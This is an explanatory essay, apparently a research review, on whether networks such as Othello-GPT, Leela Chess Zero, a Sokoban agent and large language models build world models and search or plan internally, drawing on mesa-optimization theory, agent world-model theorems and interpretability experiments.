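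The original finding that Othello-GPT represents the board is not evidence that it searches. A network that searched and one that only listed legal moves would both need to represent the board, and both could pass these tests.

The case against search in the synthetic model is mostly theoretical. Training gives the network no reason to develop a search for good moves, and a search would use up some of its limited computation. The experiments don't rule out a search whose results never affect the output, though it is hard to see why training would produce one. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the championship model, because the players in its training games were trying to win, which made good moves more likely to come next.

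### Tasks that might reward search

We can't conclude from this that sequence models in general don't search. The argument depends on random play, and most training data isn't random.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss which tasks would favour a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need to search. In a more varied environment, training can't prepare a separate response for every situation, and it may be more efficient to produce a network that works out a response each time.

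They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possibilities. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to produce a network that can do *x* bits of optimization by itself. Whatever remains has to be shared among the *N* situations, so each one receives

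(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

If *f* is smooth and rises ever more steeply, this is greatest where the slope of *f* equals *N*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best value of *x* is *N*/2, provided *P* is large enough to allow it. A more varied environment therefore makes it worthwhile for the network to do more of the work itself.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs its own response doesn't fit the synthetic model, because the same rules determine which moves are legal on every Othello board. It fits strong play better, since the best move depends on details that may never have occurred in training.

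They also suggest that predicting people may favour search. People often choose by comparing options, so a network that predicts their choices well might have to reproduce something like their judgement. This applies to human Othello games and to nearly everything a language model learns from, but not to random Othello games.

There are also reasons to doubt that training would produce an internal search. A search is often a short program, which is one reason to expect training to find it, but running it can take a lot of computation. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer's layers don't share weights, so if a search had to evaluate positions at several stages, the transformer would need to learn the evaluation separately at each one. This favours heuristics, or searches that finish quickly and rarely reuse the same procedure.

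Good play alone does not show that a network searches, either. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that AlphaGo Zero still played Go very well without its hand-written tree search, with a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The network may have considered future moves internally or relied on very good heuristics. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine one trained on a task where look-ahead would help, as later studies of chess and puzzle-playing networks did.

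### Does checking legality count as search?

The synthetic model may seem to meet the 2019 definition already. It has 60 candidate moves and gives a high probability only to those that meet a criterion, which is trapping at least one opposing disc. Li and colleagues also suggest that an experienced player could guess the network's goal from the latent saliency maps, and Li's essay identifies that goal as making legal moves. According to Nanda, playing legal moves is "literally the only thing" the network cares about.

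On a broad reading of the definition, the answer is yes, because the network evaluates a set of possible outputs and selects those that score well on a criterion. After E3 and D3, it narrows 60 squares to five, which is log₂(60/5), or about 3.6 bits of optimization. It checks the squares in parallel, but the definition doesn't require a search to check them one at a time. Many of the network's neurons also detect the lines that make particular moves legal, so it arguably represents its criterion explicitly.

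But many computations would qualify on this reading. NicholasKees and janus give the example of an image classifier, which reduces a picture full of noise and irrelevant detail to a single label, layer by layer. They say this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers, although training has optimized them to make few errors. Othello-GPT resembles a classifier that labels each of 60 squares "legal" or "illegal".

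There are two further reasons to think Othello-GPT isn't a planner. First, it doesn't select a move, since the synthetic model's best output gives every legal move the same probability. Anyone using it to play needs a separate procedure to pick one. Second, a search for a good move would have to rank the legal moves, and the model's training discourages this.

The criterion also doesn't seem to be an input that can be replaced. One small change would make the greedy program choose the move with the fewest flips instead of the most. In Othello-GPT, the criterion is spread over hundreds of neurons, and nobody has found a single place where a researcher could replace it. Editing the internal board changes the position to which the network applies the criterion, but not the criterion itself.

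Chawla and colleagues were able to steer a network's predictions from one game's legal moves to another's. The two games, standard Othello and NoMidFlip, have the same rule for which moves are legal and differ only in which discs flip. Steering therefore changed which board the network relied on but not the test of legality, so the experiment is not a counterexample.

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, making legal moves is closer to the network's purpose than to its goal. Even this is approximate, because the base objective was to predict the next move, and legal moves were the best predictions when the games were random. The saliency maps show which squares affect the output, so they would look much the same whether the network represented legality as an objective or had just learned which patterns make a move likely.

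"No" is the better answer, but the definition alone doesn't settle it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general, precise definition of an optimizer, and they don't say exactly when a network represents an objective explicitly. *Searching for Search* ends by admitting that its authors don't really understand the question of whether a system is doing search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts that a transformer's attention layers might technically meet the definition of an optimizer, because they scan many inputs and reweight them, but calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers. It treats search as a matter of degree and compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of working through trees of moves, rather than working through one on the spot. On this view, we should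 ask how much planning a network can do and how far ahead, rather than whether it is an optimizer. Finding the legal moves in the synthetic model's games requires no planning.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer wouldn't require explicit search. A thermostat shows why someone might want a wider definition. It measures how far a room is from a target temperature and acts to reduce the difference, without comparing possible futures. If that counts as having a goal, a network without search could have one too. The Othello experiments found nothing comparable in the synthetic model, such as a preferred final board or an estimate of how far the current board is from it, but they weren't designed to look for one.

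## Whether playing well requires a full model of the board

The synthetic model represents the board accurately but was not trained to choose good moves, so having a world model does not make a network an agent. The Othello-GPT results at first seemed to be evidence that a system can also play well without an accurate world model, because the network represented the board less accurately when it learned from games played by people who were trying to win.

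### Human games and the size of the training set

Li and colleagues ran the same probes on both trained networks. The lowest error rates at any layer, in per cent, were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship model | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic model | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The championship model's board had an error rate of 9.4%, or about six wrong squares, compared with about one for the synthetic model. It was most accurate at layer 4 and then got worse, while the synthetic model's board kept improving until layer 7. The championship model's saliency maps were also more diffuse.

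Nanda thought that the championship model represented the board much less well than the synthetic model, and suggested that crude heuristics might work well enough while taking up less space. Nanda estimated that the board takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream, so a network that could manage without it would save a lot of space. Nanda also described the championship model as "trained to be good at Othello", but this is a loose description because the model learned to predict what people played, including their mistakes.

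The synthetic model also trained on about 180 times as many games, which alone might explain its better internal board. *Large language models learn to represent the world* first suggested that the gap in legal moves arose because the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. In a later review of the post, its author called this a substantial error and said that the difference in training data was the more likely cause. Small training sets cause problems even when there is no strategy to learn. Yuan and Søgaard's language models, trained on only 20,000 games, often predicted illegal moves in random games.

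Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a network on either 112,000 random games or millions of human ones. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried something close to the second option by switching to chess, which has far more recorded games. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Both had the same width and number of attention heads as Othello-GPT. They learned to predict the next character in games written in ordinary chess notation.

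Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece, six for each side. They were right 99.1% of the time on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

Karvonen also edited the encoded board. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled five new moves. Without the edit, about 41% of the networks' moves were legal on a board with that piece removed. With the edit, 90.4% were legal for the smaller network and 92.0% for the larger one. The edits had side effects, such as making other pawns less distinct on the encoded board. As in Othello, edits worked best in the middle of the network. Editing a single layer of the smaller network gave at most 85.5% legal moves, and editing only the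 last layer did hardly better than no edit.

A network can therefore learn an accurate board from the games of people who are trying to win, so the championship model's poor board is more likely due to its small training set. The chess result is not conclusive for Othello, because chess pieces never change colour and the board is easier to track. The chess network also predicts players of all strengths, and a system trained only to win might represent less of the board.

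### What a perfect player could ignore

Nanda's remark led to an exchange in 2023 between the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. A reader had suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing those layers, and then adding new layers that would learn to play well, so that the finished player would contain a board researchers could read. Branwen expected this to fail if training made the player perfect, because it would then ignore every part of the board that doesn't affect whether it wins.

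Branwen imagined a version of Othello in which the player can press a "win" button on the first turn. A system trained only to win would learn to press the button and would not need to know anything else about the game. Branwen's real example was the chess endgame table, which gives the best play for every position with only a few pieces left. The table contains no human-interpretable concepts of chess, although computing it required some model of the game.

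The table is a weaker example than the button, because anyone who uses it has to look up the current position and so still needs a record of the board. They don't need a forward model or a compact set of rules, since the table already gives a move for each position.

Ordinary Othello has no such button, but a perfect player can leave a great deal of the game out of its model. In the 4 by 4 position from the previous section, White wins by playing D4 and loses by playing B1. A perfect player never chooses B1, so it needs no information about the boards that follow that move. A network that predicts random games does need that information, because half of the random games that reach this position continue with B1.

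Turner called Branwen's position a "strong claim" and asked what convergence results supported it for networks of this kind. Developers usually stop training long before a network is perfect, so a result about the limit may have little bearing on the networks they produce. Turner also pointed out that different sets of weights can produce the same perfect play, some with a world model and others with heuristics. On this view, we should ask what training tends to produce from a given starting network.

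Branwen accepted part of this. Branwen expected most systems trained by reward to keep traces of what they had learned before, except on simple problems such as Othello. A large language model put in control of a robot, for example, would probably keep most of its knowledge of the world. But a smaller model trained to imitate it might never acquire the parts it didn't need. Researchers checking the smaller model's safety by examining its understanding of the world could then find the relevant part missing.

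Branwen is right that a perfect player could ignore parts of the board, but wrong to treat Othello-GPT as a model that had already learned to do so. The championship model started from random weights, so it never had a better representation of the board to discard. Its training didn't reward winning, and it still made illegal moves. A direct test would be to train the synthetic model further to win, then use probes to measure how much of its board representation remains.

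### Models that are good enough for planning

Branwen said that perfect players would become "value-equivalent". The term comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who studied systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Such a model predicts the next state and the reward for each action. The system uses it to estimate how good a state *s* is under a policy *π*, which is a rule for choosing actions:

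*T*<sub>*π*</sub>[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ v*(*s*′)]

Here *a* is the action that *π* chooses, *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state and *v* gives a value to every state. The factor *γ*, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same results with either model for every policy and value function in those sets.

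A model can be wrong about the 4 by 4 position and still be accurate enough to play it well. Suppose it gets one flip wrong just before this position and predicts a black disc on B4 instead of a white one. White should play D4 on either board. On the true board, D4 traps the black disc on C4 against B4. On the mistaken board, it traps the discs on both B4 and C4 against A4. The two boards are identical after the move, so they have the same value, defined as White's winning margin when both sides play their best. That margin is four discs.

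Now suppose the system also has to work out what would happen if White played B1. Black would win by four discs on the true board but by eight on the mistaken one, so the model is no longer good enough for everything the system uses it to do.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. Adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and if the system has to handle all of them, only the true model is left. They recommend that a system with limited capacity use a simpler model suited to its purpose. They argue that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it.

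This supports Branwen's claim that a player can leave details out of its model and still play well, but it doesn't show that training will remove them. A value-equivalent model still predicts the consequences of actions, so it is a reduced forward model, whereas the player with the "win" button needs no model at all.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much a perfect policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with *N* states and *M* possible actions in each, about which we initially know nothing. We then learn which policy earns the most reward. There are *M*<sup>*N*</sup> policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and each is the best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is best therefore rules out all but one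 part in *M*<sup>*N*</sup> of the possibilities, which amounts to

*N* log₂ *M* bits

Specifying a policy's action in each of 20 states, with 5 actions to choose from, takes about 46 bits. Fully describing the same environment would take 1,900 separate probabilities. The 46 bits include the policy's choices in states it may rarely or never visit. Learning only its first action, such as pressing the "win" button, would give us at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

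### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seem to contradict Branwen. They prove that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their theorem relies on these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
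- The effects of actions follow fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By giving the agent different goals and watching what it does, an observer can estimate *P* with an error of at most

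√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model.

The proof works by making the agent place bets. Suppose the goal is to try an action ten times, and the agent's first move commits it to predicting that the action will have a certain result either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the true probability of that result is 0.3, a good agent bets on "more than 2" when *k* is 2, and on "at most 3" when *k* is 3. The value of *k* at which its bet changes gives the approximate probability. If an agent bets well on every action in every state, its bets therefore reveal how the whole environment works.

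This doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The condition on success is demanding, and an agent that fails completely at even one goal doesn't meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version that requires good performance only on average. Nayebi also covers agents that act partly at random and agents that can't observe the full state and so need some memory of what has happened. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability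 and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to the same two cases and reduces the number of goals an agent must be able to pursue.

In an earlier theorem, the goal stays fixed and the environment changes instead. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows what has changed and continues to make nearly optimal decisions. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. If an agent can cope with a large enough set of such changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions.

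That model covers only the things that affect how well the agent does. The theorem also requires that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its success. Othello doesn't meet the second condition because every move changes the board, though Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such cases.

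Neither theorem contradicts Branwen, because a system that can only play to win doesn't meet the conditions. It couldn't lose on request, or finish with a black disc in a chosen corner. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never depend on the difference. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models are adequate as a system has to answer more questions. A player that only has to win can therefore ignore much of what it would need to track if it had to reach any board on request.

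The theorems don't apply directly to Othello-GPT, which never receives a goal. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a forward model, not the kind of record Li and colleagues found. Richens and colleagues recover the model from an agent's choices, without looking at its activations, so their theorem doesn't imply that a probe would find a board inside the agent or that the agent uses its model to plan.

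### From a world model to an agent

The theorems prove that certain capable agents have world models, but not that everything with a world model is an agent. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from a model and the agent's behaviour. Their own method derives the model from the behaviour and the goal. A model alone determines neither the goal nor the behaviour. Someone could use the same perfect model of Othello to build a program that plays to win, one that plays to lose, or one that only lists legal moves.

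Richens and Everitt prove a near converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective. But someone still has to supply the objective and find those decisions.

Karvonen's chess networks may seem closer to being agents, because they represent how strong the players are. This information is useful for prediction even if the network has no interest in winning. If a player's choice depends on the board and on skill *s*, the best prediction is

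*P*(move | game) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | game) *P*(move | board, *s*)

Suppose strong players find a certain move 80% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. If the game so far suggests a 90% chance that the player is weak, the best estimate of the move's probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. A network that always predicted the strong move would do worse.

Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether the white player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the activations should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make the network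 play like a weaker one.

The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The win rates, in per cent and with a draw counting as half a win, were:

| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
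| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Both networks played much worse after a random start. Karvonen suggests that the random moves led them to represent the players as weak and so predict weak moves. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Unfamiliar positions may also have been harder for the networks, but adding the skill vector recovered much of the lost strength, so they could have played better.

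This is how a good predictor should behave, but it would be strange for a system trying to win. Such a system would play as well as it could from any position, however badly the game had begun.

The skill vector also isn't the kind of replaceable goal that NicholasKees and janus proposed as a sign of internal search. Weak players want to win too, so changing the vector changes how well the network's moves serve that aim, not the aim itself. Karvonen hypothesises that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, which then influences the move it predicts. The network could find the strong moves by recognising familiar patterns or by looking ahead, and this hypothesis doesn't settle which.

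## Tests that found look-ahead in other networks

A chess network can find a strong move by looking ahead or by recognising a familiar pattern, and Karvonen's experiments could not distinguish between the two. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this question in a much stronger network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used probes and interventions, as in the Othello work, but targeted future moves instead of the current board.

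Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally pairs a neural network with a separate search program. The network suggests promising moves, and the search program explores where they lead. The researchers used only the network, so any look-ahead had to happen in one pass through its 15 layers. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

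The network is a transformer that takes the current board as input instead of a list of moves, with one position for each of the 64 squares. Its developers trained it to match the results of an earlier network's searches. This training rewards working out how a game might continue, unlike the synthetic model's training on random Othello games.

### A chess move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

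In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before either side has moved, and this should affect how it rates the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then used *activation patching*, running Leela on the original board but replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the winning move becomes less likely, the replaced activations held information that Leela needed.

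In the early layers, patching had the most effect at the square the researchers changed. In the middle layers, the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. In the last layers, the destination of the first move mattered most. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

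This result alone doesn't prove that Leela looks ahead, because the activations for h4 may also represent facts about the current position, such as which pieces can reach that square. Two further experiments tested for look-ahead more specifically.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

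Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move and blocked them from reading that move's destination square, but kept the link to the square the piece would come from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. This is hard to explain without look-ahead, because what a rook would attack from h4 matters only if the rook is going to move there.

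Finally, a probe given the first move's destination identified the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead but not of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also don't explain in detail how it computes that line. Their puzzles are unusual because in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, and Leela may not look ahead at all in simpler positions.

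### Longer lines and stricter baselines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves in the same line. A probe could still detect the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, with accuracy that was low but higher than on an untrained network. Cruz concluded that the seventh move was near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head in the twelfth layer was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.

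Cruz also examined 609 puzzles for signs that Leela considers alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led Leela to choose the other. This fits with Leela considering both lines, but it doesn't show that Leela scores the two outcomes and picks the better one. Separate patterns favouring each first move could produce the same switch.

An untrained network is a fairly weak baseline for probes of future moves, because the best reply often follows from the current board. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stricter baseline to study an image-generating model trained to draw only its own chess move. Probes on the model's activations could predict both the opponent's reply and the model's follow-up. They did better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move, so the model had computed some of what is needed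 to find the later moves. The result doesn't show that the model used this information to choose its move.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and then rejects

Look-ahead does not always determine what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would produce. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the last layer gave a different one.

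They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the three kinds of test. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller. A probe identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Removing the single attention weight again made the winning move less likely. The look-ahead seemed to be working, but something later in the network overrode it.

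The cause seems to be a preference for safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles. When the researchers edited layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more but failed 129 that Leela had previously solved.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on the same puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective doesn't explain the errors. Leela had probably learned a general preference that was useful in ordinary games and applied it in positions where it was wrong. Its choices therefore come from a mixture of look-ahead and heuristics, so finding the look-ahead isn't enough to predict them.

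### A plan that researchers can redirect

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a small network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how the boxes move. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

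The network runs its three main layers three times before each action and keeps a memory between actions. It can therefore continue a computation over many steps, which Othello-GPT can't do within its eight layers.

For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which a box would later be pushed from it. The probe's F1 score was 86.4%. They then edited the activations to change the predicted direction:

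*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) *p* / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation vector, *p* is the probe's direction for the desired push, and *α* is the target probe score. The edit makes the smallest change that raises the score to *α*, and leaves *h* unchanged if the score is already at least that high.

On average, the network followed the edited direction 43.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 77.8% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The difference arises partly because the edits could not make the network push a box where it would obviously get stuck.

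In a nearly empty level, the researchers edited the network's plan over four steps, and the network followed the edited plan. When they stopped editing, it switched to a route with fewer turns. The edited activations therefore controlled the network's actions, but the network could also revise the plan.

More computation improved the plan. When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps at the start, the network solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The probe's predictions of later pushes also became more complete and accurate during the pause. Without a forced pause, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually early in a level. Six steps of waiting removed about 75% of these early circles, so the network seems to use the circles to gain time to compute.

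This behaviour suggested search, but the researchers could not find several plans represented at the same time or any values used to compare them. They concluded that the internal evidence was conclusive for a plan but very weak for search.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

A later study of the same network came closer to identifying a search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan from the network's activations without a probe. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, one in each channel. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Other channels represent the player's movements in the same way.

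The researchers identified 59 channels that store parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights between channels extend a path one square at a time. If a box's path goes right from one square, these weights also activate "right" on the next square, where the box would arrive. They therefore encode part of a forward model, or *transition model* in the study's terms. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

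Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along a path, which can erase the path and let another replace it. When two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

The 2025 study compares these activations to a *value function*, which estimates how good a state or action is. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them, obstacles weaken paths, and the stronger path usually determines the action. But the activations don't include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The network tends to take a shorter path because it connects to the target sooner, not because it has a higher value.

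Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Their case is much stronger than the case for Othello-GPT, because this network builds alternative sequences of future actions and chooses among them. It may not fully meet the 2019 definition, depending on how explicitly a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective. The goal of moving boxes to targets seems to be built into the weights that start and extend paths, rather than stored as an input that researchers could replace.

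### Planning a rhyme

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the Leela and Sokoban results each concern one game and a limited number of future moves. Rhyming poetry provides a similar test for language models, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or chosen the word first and written the line to fit.

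The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other position they tested.

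In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at this point, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injections also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which is evidence that the model was writing towards it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as evidence that a next-token predictor can look more than one token ahead. The result does show that, but the plan covers only one line, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always make one. The experiment also doesn't show that the model compares complete lines before choosing a rhyme.

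### Where other language models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between activations for first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference to the activations at one token. In one example, a line ending "where true joy will sing" became one ending "bathed in a golden light".

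The edit changed the rhyme in every model when the researchers applied it to the last word of the first line. The next line has to rhyme with that word, so a model could produce this result without planning, by using the edited word only when it reaches the rhyme. Applying the edit at the line break is a better test of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own. That edit had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

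Probes can also mislead about where a plan has an effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model they tested from each of three families. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of lines. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the edit had almost no effect, although replacing activations at the last word worked well. The Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not rely on it, much like the networks trained on Othello variants whose boards could be decoded but resisted editing.

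Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also found no effect at the line break in four smaller models, which had between 0.6 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the activations there in every layer changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how widely the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require evidence of two abilities. In *forward planning*, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word or idea. Qwen3 14B, the largest model whose internals they fully analyzed, did both in a simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" early enough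 to choose "an" instead of "a".

On the harder task of writing couplets, editing the rhyme features made the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any more likely, so there was little evidence of backward planning.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. The intended rhyme appeared more often than expected by chance, so the preceding words must have favoured it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to apply the edit, so the model had another source of information about the rhyme. This may have hidden a small contribution from the preceding words.

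### Search on larger graphs

These examples don't show that transformers easily learn a general method of search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (ICLR 2025), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The networks learned to do this when given suitable training examples. Each layer expanded the set of points known to be reachable from each point, so the search could cover many more points with each added layer.

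But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor training the networks to write out intermediate steps solved the problem. A transformer can therefore learn a real search procedure and still fail to learn one that works on larger problems.

The Sokoban network applies the same weights to every square and reuses its layers over time, so once it has learned to extend a path by one square, it can repeat the operation. A standard transformer may have to learn the operation again in each layer.

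### The missing Othello test

The table compares these results with the original edits to Othello-GPT.

| Network | Training objective | What researchers decoded | What they edited | What the edit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, synthetic model | Predict the next move in random games | The present board | A disc on the encoded board | Which next moves it predicted |
| Leela | Match the results of a search program | The player's follow-up move | Information about that move | The probability of the winning first move |
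| Sokoban network | Earn reward by moving boxes to targets | Future pushes | The direction of a future push | Where the player pushed the box |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predict text, then act as an assistant | Candidate rhymes for the next line | The planned word | The last word and the words before it |
| Gemma 3 27B | Predict text, with later training for some versions | The next line's rhyme | Activations at the line break | The rhyme |

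No published study appears to have tested an Othello sequence model in the same way, by decoding or editing its future moves. Yuan and Søgaard came closest by having their models generate two consecutive moves instead of one. This tests what a model can produce, but not whether it represented the second move when it chose the first.

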